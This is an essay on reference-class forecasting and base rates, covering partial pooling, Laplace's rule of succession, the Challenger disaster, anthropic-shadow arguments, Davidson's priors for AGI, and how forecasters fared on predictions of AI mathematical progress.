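In an invented example, an insurer has records of 1,000 boats, of which 100 were wooden and 50 sank. A single rate of 5% for all boats has an AIC of 399.0 (lower is better). If eight of the wooden boats sank, separate rates for wooden boats and the rest have an AIC of 399.2, so the insurer should use 5% for every boat. If nine of them sank, separate rates have an AIC of 397.9, so one more sinking means the insurer should raise its forecast for wooden boats from 5% to 9%.

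James Franklin, a mathematician and philosopher who replied to Cheng in 2010, proposed choosing features rather than classes. He held that the right class for a case consists of everything that shares all its relevant features, and that a feature is relevant if it varies with the outcome in the data. Roth and Tolbert give an example of choosing badly. At a Washington club where most attendants were black, a white woman ordered the historian John Hope Franklin, a black member, to fetch her coat. She relied on his race, which was a weak clue that he was an attendant, and ignored the nearly perfect clue that he wasn't wearing the uniform all the attendants wore.

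As an analyst considers more features, James Franklin's method runs into the problem that made Reichenbach's rule fail, because few or no past cases may share all the relevant features. The method can also treat irrelevant features as relevant. If an analyst tests 100 features unrelated to the outcome at the usual 5% significance level, about five will seem relevant by chance.

Partial pooling avoids having to choose one class. It starts from the rate in a broad class and moves towards the rate in a narrow one as the narrow class gains cases. A simple version is:

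estimate = (events in narrow class + m × broad rate) / (cases in narrow class + m)

The broad rate gets the same weight as m cases from the narrow class. If m is 100, the forecast for wooden boats is 6.5% when eight of the 100 sank and 7% when nine did, so the sudden jump disappears. The next table also uses an m of 100 and a broad rate of 5%, but the narrow class's rate is 20%.

| Cases in the narrow class | Events | Pooled estimate |
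|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 6.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 18.6% |

The right m depends on how much the true rates of narrow classes vary. If b is the broad rate and v is the variance of those true rates, then m is b(1 − b)/v − 1. With a broad rate of 5%, an m of 100 means that the true rates typically differ from 5% by about two percentage points. If they differ more, m should be smaller, which gives the narrow class more weight.

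Pooling usually reduces the average error over many classes, but it is least accurate for a class that really is exceptional. If one type of boat sinks 20% of the time and the insurer has seen only ten, the pooled forecast will be far too low. The insurer also needs records of many types of boat to estimate m, and still has to choose the broad class. Pooling wooden fishing boats with all wooden boats gives a different forecast from pooling them with all fishing boats.

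### Two models and many patients

Roth and Tolbert show that the problem becomes easier when someone makes many forecasts. Suppose a hospital has two models that predict whether patients will return within twelve weeks, and for 1,000 patients one model predicts a 10% chance and the other 30%. The hospital can count how many of them came back. Whatever the number, at least one model was wrong by ten percentage points or more on average. The hospital can correct that model, which lowers its Brier score, and then look for the next group on which the two disagree. Each correction lowers the score by some minimum amount and the score can't go below zero, so the process must end.

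By one calculation, 800 rounds and 34,000 records would be enough to make the forecasts of a typical pair of models agree to within five percentage points for 95% of people. The calculation leaves out some constants, so these figures are only rough. They are still encouraging for hospitals and insurers, which often have that many records.

The result is less encouraging for rare events. Two models that give a patient a 0.1% and a 4% chance of dying agree to within five percentage points, though one figure is 40 times the other. Reducing the tolerance to 0.1 points would take billions of records by the same formula. The 5% of people on whom the models may still disagree could also include the cases that matter most. Roth and Tolbert accept that their method can't solve the problem for one individual. For example, if Alfred is the only Canadian scout who will ever attend a rodeo, two good models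 can disagree about him forever.

### Arguments about the outside view

Many disputes over reference classes involve no data set. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complained that people had stretched the term "outside view" far beyond counting similar cases. He had heard people use it for extending a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to experts, dismissing an idea because it sounded weird, and setting a prior probability by intuition alone. He listed one well-known model of AI progress both among these uses and among the things people called the inside view. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class.

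Kokotajlo had no objection to most of these methods, but he worried that evidence for one was making the others seem credible. Kahneman's curriculum expert could recall how long similar teams had taken, but that is no reason to reject a claim because it sounds like science fiction. He therefore wanted people to stop using both terms and name the method instead.

One reader replied that he had rarely seen this confusion, and that people usually made clear which kind of outside view they meant. He thought most of the items had something in common, because they relied on statistics or track records rather than a causal model, and that intellectuals in general used such methods too little. He preferred "an outside view" to "the outside view", which suggests there is only one. Kokotajlo's advice seems right whichever of them described the conversations more accurately, because someone who has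 to say "I am using a reference class" will soon be asked which one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that a new name would help. He expected people to pick whichever class gave the answer they wanted and then claim the authority of forecasting research. As a test, he proposed that comparing a case to a class is only an analogy if the case differs from the class's members more than they differ from one another. He thought the evidence for the outside view came from cases like predicting how late someone will buy Christmas presents this year from how late they bought them in previous years. Five historical events that all ended the same way don't provide that kind of evidence about a sixth.

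Another reader objected that the difference is one of degree. Even with the presents, someone has to judge that this year is like the last ten and decide whether to count ten years or a whole adult life. That is true, but differences of degree can be large, and the test does rule out some bad arguments. Its main weakness is that it needs a way to measure difference. Shonubi's last load was close to the median of the 117 couriers, so he fits the class well by weight. But all 117 were caught, while his earlier trips went undetected, so those trips differ from every case in the class in that respect. Which feature should count depends on whether heavy loads are easier to detect, which the test can't determine.

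In the same discussion, the members of an informal reference class turned out to be less alike than they first seemed. The reader who defended outside views recalled that some people had recently compared AI systems to insects in intelligence. He was suspicious because others had said similar things decades earlier, including Nick Bostrom and the roboticists Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks. Someone answered that Bostrom's remark looked like a quip. The first reader then checked and found that Moravec had been brief and vague, and he recalled that Brooks had claimed only to come close to insect intelligence. He remained somewhat suspicious but agreed that careful recent work might not belong with these cases. They made progress by examining the members of the class one at a time, which is what people normally do when they take the inside view.

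That supports David Manheim's point about COVID-19, that choosing a class takes a model. In *Multitudinous outside views*, Manheim also considers the leader of North Korea. One could start from the life expectancy of North Korean men, which is 68, or from his father and grandfather, who lived to 70 and 82. Dictators seem a better class. Dictators of small nuclear powers who saw what happened to Muammar Gaddafi after he gave up his weapons programme seem better still, but that class has only one member.

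His other example is Tesla's share price, which stood at $1,800 in 2020 after spending 90% of the previous year between $200 and $1,000. Past prices were useless for predicting the price six months later. But if one models a share price as a random walk, in which each change is unrelated to the last, one should count the sizes of past changes instead, and the choice of shares matters less. In forecasting tournaments, Manheim instead took his probabilities from the prices of options, contracts whose value depends on a share's future price, and he recalls easily beating superforecasters who had built models from historical data.

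Manheim recommends considering several models, and his readers suggested weighting the classes. He thought weighting was better than nothing but not as good as a useful causal model. One reader was unsatisfied and offered $100 to anyone who could solve the problem by the end of the following year. Even without a solution, some choices may be better than others. A reader of Kokotajlo's list pointed out that forecasters in Tetlock's tournaments also had to choose among many possible classes, and the best of them still forecast well. But their questions resolved soon, and they learned from the results.

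### When data can settle the dispute

Two people who prefer different reference classes can settle the disagreement by back-testing if they have enough past cases and agree on how to record the relevant features. They test both classes on cases that neither person has used to make a forecast. For example, they might calculate each class's rates from records up to 2015, use those rates to forecast the cases after 2015, and compare the Brier or logarithmic scores.

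The number of cases the two sides need rises quickly as the event becomes rarer. Suppose one side's class gives a rate twice as high as the other's, and the higher rate is correct. They would then need an average of 67 cases to reach a likelihood ratio of about 20 in its favour if the rates are 10% and 20%, about 770 if they are 1% and 2%, and about 7,700 if they are 0.1% and 0.2%. Each of these totals would include about 15 events. At a rate of 2% a year, 15 pandemics would take about 750 years, and few people would accept that the first of those years were like the last.

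Anyone choosing a reference class should also fix the rule for choosing it before looking at the results. Suppose the true rate of an event is 10%, and someone can choose among 20 separate classes of 50 cases each. There is a 50% chance that at least one class will show a rate of 2% or less, and a 39% chance that at least one will show 20% or more. An advocate for either side therefore has a good chance of finding an accurate count that supports them. Requiring them to name the class first, or to test it on new cases afterwards, removes this advantage.

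People often find it harder to agree on features than on scores. Two engineers may both accept that a dam's age matters but disagree about whether to count from its construction or its last major repair. They can test both versions if the records include both dates, but not a feature that nobody recorded, such as how tired the inspectors were.

Past cases can't show the effect of a feature that is completely new. Suppose an engineer has records of 5,000 dams and wants to forecast whether a dam made from a material nobody has used before will fail. The records can show how height, age and rainfall affect failure, but they contain no information about the new material.

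The engineer can't detect this problem with the statistical methods. Adding the new material to a model raises k by one and leaves L unchanged, so the AIC is always better without it. Feature selection also discards it, because a feature that never varied can't be correlated with anything. In partial pooling, the narrow class has no cases, so the estimate is exactly the broad rate. All three methods would give the same results whether the new material was stronger or weaker than concrete.

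To improve the forecast, the engineer needs evidence from outside the class, such as laboratory tests of the material or a sound theory of how it cracks. Without that, giving a range over the plausible classes is more honest than picking one. The range may be enough for the decision. Suppose the classes put the chance of failure at 0.5%, 2% and 8%. An evacuation plan that is worth its cost at any chance above 0.1% is justified under all three. But if the dam is worth building only when the chance is below 5%, the engineer has to find out how the new material behaves before deciding whether to abandon the project.

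## What a record of zero says about an event that has never happened

The records of older dams include some failures, but other events, such as human extinction or the first crash of a new kind of aircraft, have no past cases to count. The record of epidemics is probably too mild because the worst ones haven't happened yet, and a record of zero is the extreme form of the same problem. An event that has never happened may still be possible, just as someone who has driven for a month without a crash could still have one, so a base rate of zero shouldn't be read as a probability of zero.

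### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a better estimate in the eighteenth century. If an event has happened in s out of n trials, his rule of succession gives the chance that it will happen on the next trial:

chance on the next trial = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, an event that has not happened in n trials has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening on the next one, or 1 in 12 after ten trials. This equals the event's frequency after adding two imaginary trials to the record, one with the event and one without.

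The rule follows from Bayes' theorem if the event has the same unknown chance p on every trial, the trials are independent once p is fixed, and every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the first trial. After n trials without the event, Bayes' theorem weights each value of p by (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability of such a run, and the weighted average of p is 1/(n + 2).

The third assumption affects the rule's estimate the most. It implies that the event had a 50% chance of happening on the first trial, which is reasonable for few real events. In terms of partial pooling, the rule combines the record with a broad rate of 50% and gives that rate the weight of only two cases.

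Laplace illustrated the rule with the sunrise. After 5,000 years of daily sunrises, about 1.8 million of them, the rule puts the chance that the sun won't rise tomorrow at about 1 in 1.8 million. His critics ridiculed this, but the rule is for people who know only the count, and Laplace had added that anyone who understood what causes day and night should be far more confident that the sun will rise.

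A second rule, the rule of three, gives an upper limit instead of a best guess. If an event has a chance p on each trial, the probability of n trials without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as a 95% upper bound. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the bound is 1 in 500. The true rate could be much lower, but if it were higher, the chance of seeing no cases would have been less than 5%.

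### The Space Shuttle's first 24 flights

NASA's Space Shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew. On the 25th flight, on 28 January 1986, *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch and killed all seven people on board. Just before that launch, Laplace's rule would have put the chance of a loss at 1 in 26, or 3.8%. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, found that managers put it at about 1 in 100,000 and working engineers at about 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

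The 24 safe flights were weak evidence about who was right. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 12% on the risk, far above both 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. A run of 24 safe flights was almost certain at the lower risk, but it had a 79% chance even at the higher one, so the likelihood ratio in the managers' favour was only 1.3. To support their figure from flights alone, the managers would have needed about 300,000 launches without a loss.

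The loss of *Challenger* was 1,000 times as probable by the engineers' estimate as by the managers'. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. The flights weren't all alike, since NASA redesigned the boosters after the first accident. But if the risk had been the managers' 1 in 100,000 on every flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million.

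The managers also had a reference class with many failures. NASA's range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that special care might get the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle used two of these rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials objected that the rockets in the study carried no crew, and that on a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be close to 1.

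The strongest evidence was in the shuttle's own record, but people who counted only losses missed it. On several flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. On one flight the erosion was a third as deep as the cut needed to make a ring fail in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety factor because the designers didn't intend the beam to crack.

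Counting damage instead of losses gives a higher estimate of the risk. According to the commission's main report, the O-rings were damaged on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights. Laplace's rule then gives a 5/6 chance of damage on the next cold flight. None of the seven damaged flights ended in a loss, so the rule gives a 1/9 chance that damage would lead to one. Multiplying these gives about a 9% chance of losing the next cold flight, more than twice the 1 in 26 from the count of losses.

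Even 9% was probably too low, because the forecast for the launch was below freezing and the coldest earlier flight had been at 53°F. The engineers could also explain why cold raised the risk, since cold rubber stiffens and seals gaps more slowly. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) recounts in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster company Thiokol, warned his managers of "a catastrophe of the highest order" six months before the launch. The day before it, he and four colleagues argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Their managers agreed at first, but overruled them after NASA officials objected. By then, the managers were ignoring evidence. They also made the wrong decision, since even a launch with a 91% chance of success should have waited for warmer weather.

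### What counts as a trial

To estimate the reliability of the shuttle's main engines, Feynman counted seconds of running time instead of flights. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds, the running time of one engine over 500 missions, so the failure rate was 3.2% per engine per mission. But only three of the failures came in the second half of that time, which on its own gives a rate of 1.2%. Feynman allowed for the faults that engineers had since fixed, guessed that there would be at least one new surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, and got 1 in 500. Known problems that the engineers hadn't solved would add to this risk.

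The definition of a failure mattered as much. American aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. NASA had found many cracked blades, but some people there argued that only a complete break should count, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

The same choices arise when the trials are years. Under Laplace's assumptions, the chance that an event will happen at least once in the next m trials, after n trials without it, is:

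m/(n + m + 1)

Suppose someone wants to estimate the chance that humanity will die out in the next ten years. Counting from the 1950s, when both the United States and the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs, gives about 70 years without extinction and a chance of 10/81, or 12%. Counting from the origin of the species gives about 300,000 years and a chance of 0.003%. Both records are accurate, but the first estimate is nearly 4,000 times the second.

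The size of the unit makes little difference here. Counting the 70 years as seven decades gives 11%, and counting them as 840 months gives 12.5%. The starting date matters more, and each choice requires an assumption that doesn't come from the data. Starting in the 1950s with Laplace's rule assumes that extinction had a 50% chance in the first year, and starting 300,000 years ago assumes that a year with nuclear weapons is no more dangerous than a year in the Stone Age.

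### Davidson's priors for advanced AI

Davidson (2021) tried to make these choices less arbitrary for one event that had not happened, the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AI research began in 1956, so by the end of 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI. Laplace's rule then gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

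Davidson rejected this because the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. He replaced the rule with a more general one. If the chance on the first trial is 1/N, then after n failures:

chance on the next trial = 1/(N + n/v)

The number v controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule sets N to 2 and v to 1. Davidson kept v at or just below 1 and used the four reference classes in the table to set N.

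| Reference class | Chance of AGI in the first year of research | How informative Davidson thought it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or perhaps 1/300 | Weakly |
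| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The classes with good data were the least like AGI. The figure for conjectures came from a systematic count of how long they took to resolve, but Davidson doubted that proving a theorem resembles building AGI. The first class relied on a list of 11 successes with a median time of 75 years, so he had to use judgment to account for failures. The limit from transformative technologies assumed that there had been two in all of history.

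He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a best guess of 1/300. With calendar years as trials, 1/300 gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Defining trials by growth in the total amount of research gives 8%, and defining them by growth in the computing power used to train AI gives 15%. These figures are higher because both quantities were rising fast, so each year contained more trials. He then combined these methods, allowed some chance that AGI was impossible, and reached a final estimate of 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

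Davidson also considered the argument that the count should start in 5000 BC, since people have always tried to automate their work. If every year counts equally, the forecast for 2036 drops to about 0.2%. But technology used to change far more slowly, so he also weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress. The 7,000 years before 1956 then counted for only about 140 to 220 modern years. With a first-year chance of 1/300, this lowered the forecast from 4% to about 3%.

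The forecast therefore no longer depended much on the start date, but it now depended heavily on N. Moving from 1/1,000 to 1/100 raised the calendar-year forecast from 1.5% to 9%, and Davidson admitted that a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. His reviewers suggested other reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead cheaply into gold, hard business problems, and the long gap between the first idea of a computer or an aeroplane and a working one. He wasn't sure what numbers those would give. The problem of choosing a reference class remained, although it was now easier to see how much the choice affected the forecast.

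The computer scientist Joseph Halpern, another reviewer, thought Davidson's estimate was as reasonable as any other single number but wouldn't have bet money on it. He objected to using a single number because it doesn't show how little anyone knows, and he suspected that ten clever people would think of factors Davidson had missed. He also wanted the report to discuss decisions. Davidson replied with an example in which investing in AI safety has a payoff of 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing has a payoff of 1 either way. If four out of five equally credible models put AGI far away, investing has an expected payoff of only 0.6, so someone who wants the best average result shouldn't invest. Halpern's preferred approach, which is to minimize the worst possible regret, favors investing, because the worst regret is 1 from investing and 2 from not investing.

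In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), which was based on a draft of the report, the economist Robin Hanson complained about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions, so that readers have to dig for them. The published version of the report begins with a table of its main inputs, and readers are invited to try their own.

The forecast is now mainly of historical interest. *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter summary from Coefficient Giving, explains that the forecast left out everything AI research had achieved. Davidson did this deliberately, to get a starting estimate that other evidence could then change. Someone who repeated the calendar-year calculation at the end of 2026, still counting only years without AGI, would therefore get a 2.6% chance of AGI in the next ten years, whether AI systems had improved enormously since 2020 or not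 at all.

### Whether survivors see a biased record

Extinction raises a further difficulty because only survivors can look back at the record, however dangerous their planet is. The same difficulty weakened the Brookhaven collider's safety argument.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the general problem in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). They argued that it also affects the record of catastrophes that some people could survive, such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions. If a catastrophe has a chance P of happening and observers survive it with probability Q, then the share of surviving observers who find it in their past is:

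PQ/(1 − P + PQ)

Suppose a catastrophe strikes a planet in 20% of periods and kills everyone in half of those cases (these numbers are invented). Out of 100 planets in one period, 80 have no catastrophe, ten have one that some people survive, and ten have one that kills everyone. Only ten of the 90 planets with survivors, or 11%, have a catastrophe on record, although the true rate is 20%. The gap widens as the catastrophe becomes deadlier, and if it always kills everyone, survivors never have one on record.

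Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts the argument but estimates that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of only ten to 100, which still leaves millions of years. He worries more that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, so a surprisingly small human action could set it off.

The *anthropic shadow* page on the EA Forum, a discussion site about doing good effectively, lists several arguments against the whole idea. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas denies that the historical record is biased in this way. Survivors on a dangerous planet do see too few catastrophes, but dangerous planets also leave fewer survivors, so survival is evidence of safety, and the two effects cancel.

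Comparing the 100 dangerous invented planets with 100 safer ones shows how this works. On the safer planets, catastrophes strike in 10% of periods and, as on the dangerous ones, kill everyone half the time.

| What happened in the period | Dangerous planets | Safer planets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 90 |
| A catastrophe that people survived | 10 | 5 |
| A catastrophe that killed everyone | 10 | 5 |

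Survivors who find a catastrophe in their record should double their estimate of the odds that they live on a dangerous planet, because the ratio of dangerous to safer planets among such survivors is 10 to 5. If everyone always survived, the ratio would be the same, at 20 to 10. For a quiet period, it is 80 to 90 in both cases. The deaths therefore don't change what survivors should infer from their record. Even if every catastrophe killed everyone, ten quiet periods would still favour the safer planets by about three to one.

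This works only if people may treat their own survival as evidence. Someone who has fired a possibly loaded gun at their own head 20 times should conclude that it is probably empty, even though they could not have observed anything else. Defenders of the anthropic shadow can answer that this person existed before the first shot, whereas no one existed beforehand to see whether the Earth would produce people. They may add that if the universe is so large that some planets have survivors whatever the rate, we should compare survivors only with other survivors. The shares to compare are then 10 out of 90 and 5 out of 95, and the bias returns.

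That reply amounts to choosing a reference class of observers and ignoring how many belong to it. One commenter tried to make the argument work and concluded that this was technically possible, but only with a strange, hard-to-define class. Thomas's side seems to have the better case. Evidence from elsewhere can also help. The Moon's craters record how often asteroids strike in this part of the solar system, and an impact there would not have killed anyone on Earth.

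### Natural extinction and new technology

If survival is evidence, a long history of it can limit how high natural risks are likely to be. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated such a limit in *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction* (2019), using only the fact that humans had existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million, so they treated higher rates as almost ruled out. At a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance would be 10%, so they judged that the true rate was likely to be lower. With the roughly two-million-year record of the whole human genus, the second limit falls to 1 in 870,000.

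These limits cover every natural cause, including ones nobody has thought of, and are consistent with how long other mammal species tend to last. The three researchers considered survivorship bias and thought it unlikely to change the result much. One reason is that observers have to belong to a species that has survived so far, but that species need not be old. If the yearly risk were 1 in 1,000, most people who ever asked the question should find that their species was a few thousand years old. This reason is weaker if a species needs something like 200,000 years before anyone can ask.

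At 1 in 87,000 a year, the risk over a century is about 0.1%. That figure doesn't apply to nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or any other recent invention. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues point out that their method gives no such guarantee for dangers that humanity didn't face in the past. Nearly all of the 200,000 years passed before these technologies existed, so humanity's survival through those years isn't evidence of how safe the technologies are.

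Suppose a technology arrived 70 years ago and has carried a 1% chance of causing extinction in every year since. Humanity would have had a 49% chance of surviving to the present. Those 70 years of survival therefore favour a yearly risk of one in a billion over one of 1% by only about two to one, and by the rule of three they can't rule out a yearly risk of up to about 4%. For a technology that already exists, near misses such as false alarms in nuclear warning systems and escapes of dangerous germs from laboratories can narrow this range, as the eroded O-rings did for the shuttle. A technology that nobody has built has no near misses, so the evidence has to come from outside the record, as with the dam made of a new material.

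## Base rates and mechanisms tested on forecasts of AI progress

People have predicted what AI systems would be able to do by particular dates. Some of those dates have passed, so we can score those predictions, unlike forecasts about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Forecasters who relied on the historical record were sometimes far too cautious, while at other times people with a persuasive mechanism were years too early.

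### Gold at the mathematics olympiad

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and the risk of human extinction. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the outcomes that occurred.

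| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Rapid improvement in language models probably caused all four outcomes, so they were closer to one surprise than to four. The superforecasters' figures are consistent with a chance of up to 2.3% that all four would happen, compared with about 1 in 32,000 if the outcomes were independent. Even at 2.3%, this was a bad miss, but people who make hundreds of forecasts should expect a few like it.

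Both groups made the opposite error about green technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both AI and green technology. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture, which may help explain why the two groups' overall accuracy was nearly identical.

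### Why "no change" was hard to beat

Across all the questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly.

A rule that misses every surprise can still score as well as a forecaster who gave those surprises some chance. Suppose four of 38 possible changes happen. The "no change" rule gives each change a probability of 0, so its Brier penalties add up to 4. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of the four changes that happen reduces the penalty for those to 3.24, but giving 15% to each of the 34 that don't happen adds 0.77, for a total of about 4. If the forecaster had given those 34 changes 20% each, the rule would have won easily. To beat the rule, a forecaster has to expect change in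 the right places, and the tournament's participants expected too little in AI and too much in green technology.

The tournament's overall result therefore doesn't support a forecast that AI will stand still. For a test score that rises every year, "no change" and "the trend continues" produce very different forecasts, although both rely only on past scores. Looking at the AI questions separately is fair, unlike picking out only those with surprising answers, because the organisers had grouped questions by subject before anyone knew the outcomes.

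The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" rule, but it did not beat the trend.

### One problem in 25 years

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one of these Millennium Prize Problems, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002.

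In August and September 2025 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey, asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve another or substantially help to solve it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reported median forecasts of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter of them giving at least 50% and another quarter giving 10% or less.

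Many of the low forecasters pointed out that only one of the seven problems had fallen in 25 years. As a constant rate, that is 0.04 solutions a year, and the chance of at least one in the next t years is:

1 − e^(−0.04t)

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who works on LEAP, thought this count was too generous. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he noted that the problems had existed for roughly a century on average before 2025. Counting one solution in 700 problem-years, with six problems left, gives much lower figures. The table compares both counts with the forecasts.

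| By the end of | One solution in 25 years | One solution in 700 problem-years | Median expert | Mayland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| 2030 | 19% | 4% | 20% | 40% |
| 2040 | 46% | 12% | 60% | 80% |

The longer count is flawed because the Clay Institute chose problems that were still unsolved in 2000, so the years before 2000 could not have contained a solution. Counting those years is like estimating childhood mortality from people who are now 80. The 25-year count avoids this error, but it rests on a single solution. Any rate from about 0.1% to 22% a year would be reasonably consistent with one solution in 25 years, which puts the chance by the end of 2027 between 0.2% and 40%.

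The median expert's forecasts for 2027 and 2030 almost match the 25-year count, but that count includes solutions by people working without AI. Someone who expected AI to play a part in only some solutions should have given lower forecasts, so the median expert was probably already allowing for faster progress.

High forecasters mostly ignored the count or argued that AI made it irrelevant. They cited the olympiad result, which was weeks old, and rising scores on FrontierMath, a set of problems that can take professional mathematicians hours or days. They also cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the prize problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Low forecasters replied that olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a prize problem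 can take a whole career. One of them cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems.

Forecasters' track records on other questions would not have shown whose forecasts of AI progress to believe. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared the forecasts of members of the public with their accuracy in earlier studies. On the Millennium Prize question, people who had been less accurate tended to expect faster progress, though the relationship was weak.

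### Two problems in ten weeks

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal AI system had solved one of the six remaining prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had spent about 90 years trying to find out whether a smooth flow can break down, and the system proved that it can. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million.

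On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. The Lean proof was 17 million lines long. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checking programs and confirmed the next day that every step was valid (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

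At a rate of one solution every 25 years, the chance of at least one between the end of the survey and 20 November 2026 was about 5%, and the chance of at least two was about 0.1%. At a rate of one a year, the chance of at least two would have been about 33%. The two solutions therefore favour the faster rate by around 300 to 1. This is strong evidence that the old rate no longer applied, though it doesn't establish exactly what the new rate is.

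The old rate also reflected how much work went into the problems, which people rarely noticed. Six months before the proof, Howlett (2026) reported in *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* that hardly anyone was working on the Riemann hypothesis. A year without a solution is weak evidence of a problem's difficulty if few people tried to solve it. By contrast, 10,000 agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 agent-hours, as many hours as 440 people work in a year. An agent-hour may be worth much more or less than an hour of a mathematician's time, but a count of calendar years gives that week the same weight as any other. Davidson's trials based on research or computing power would have avoided this problem.

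### Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis

The forecasts made just before the proof are harder to defend than those from 2025. In July 2026, forecasts on the site Metaculus still put a solution in the 2040s. Häggström (2026) recounts in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the site's central estimate was 2035 a few days before the announcement, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month earlier.

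By then, forecasters knew about the Navier–Stokes proof and the 722 manuscripts OpenAI had announced on 6 October. Each manuscript solved a well-known open problem, and one concerned a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Since July, Metaculus had moved its estimate at least five years earlier, so its users had taken some account of AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that many of them don't update their forecasts often, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still much later than 2026.

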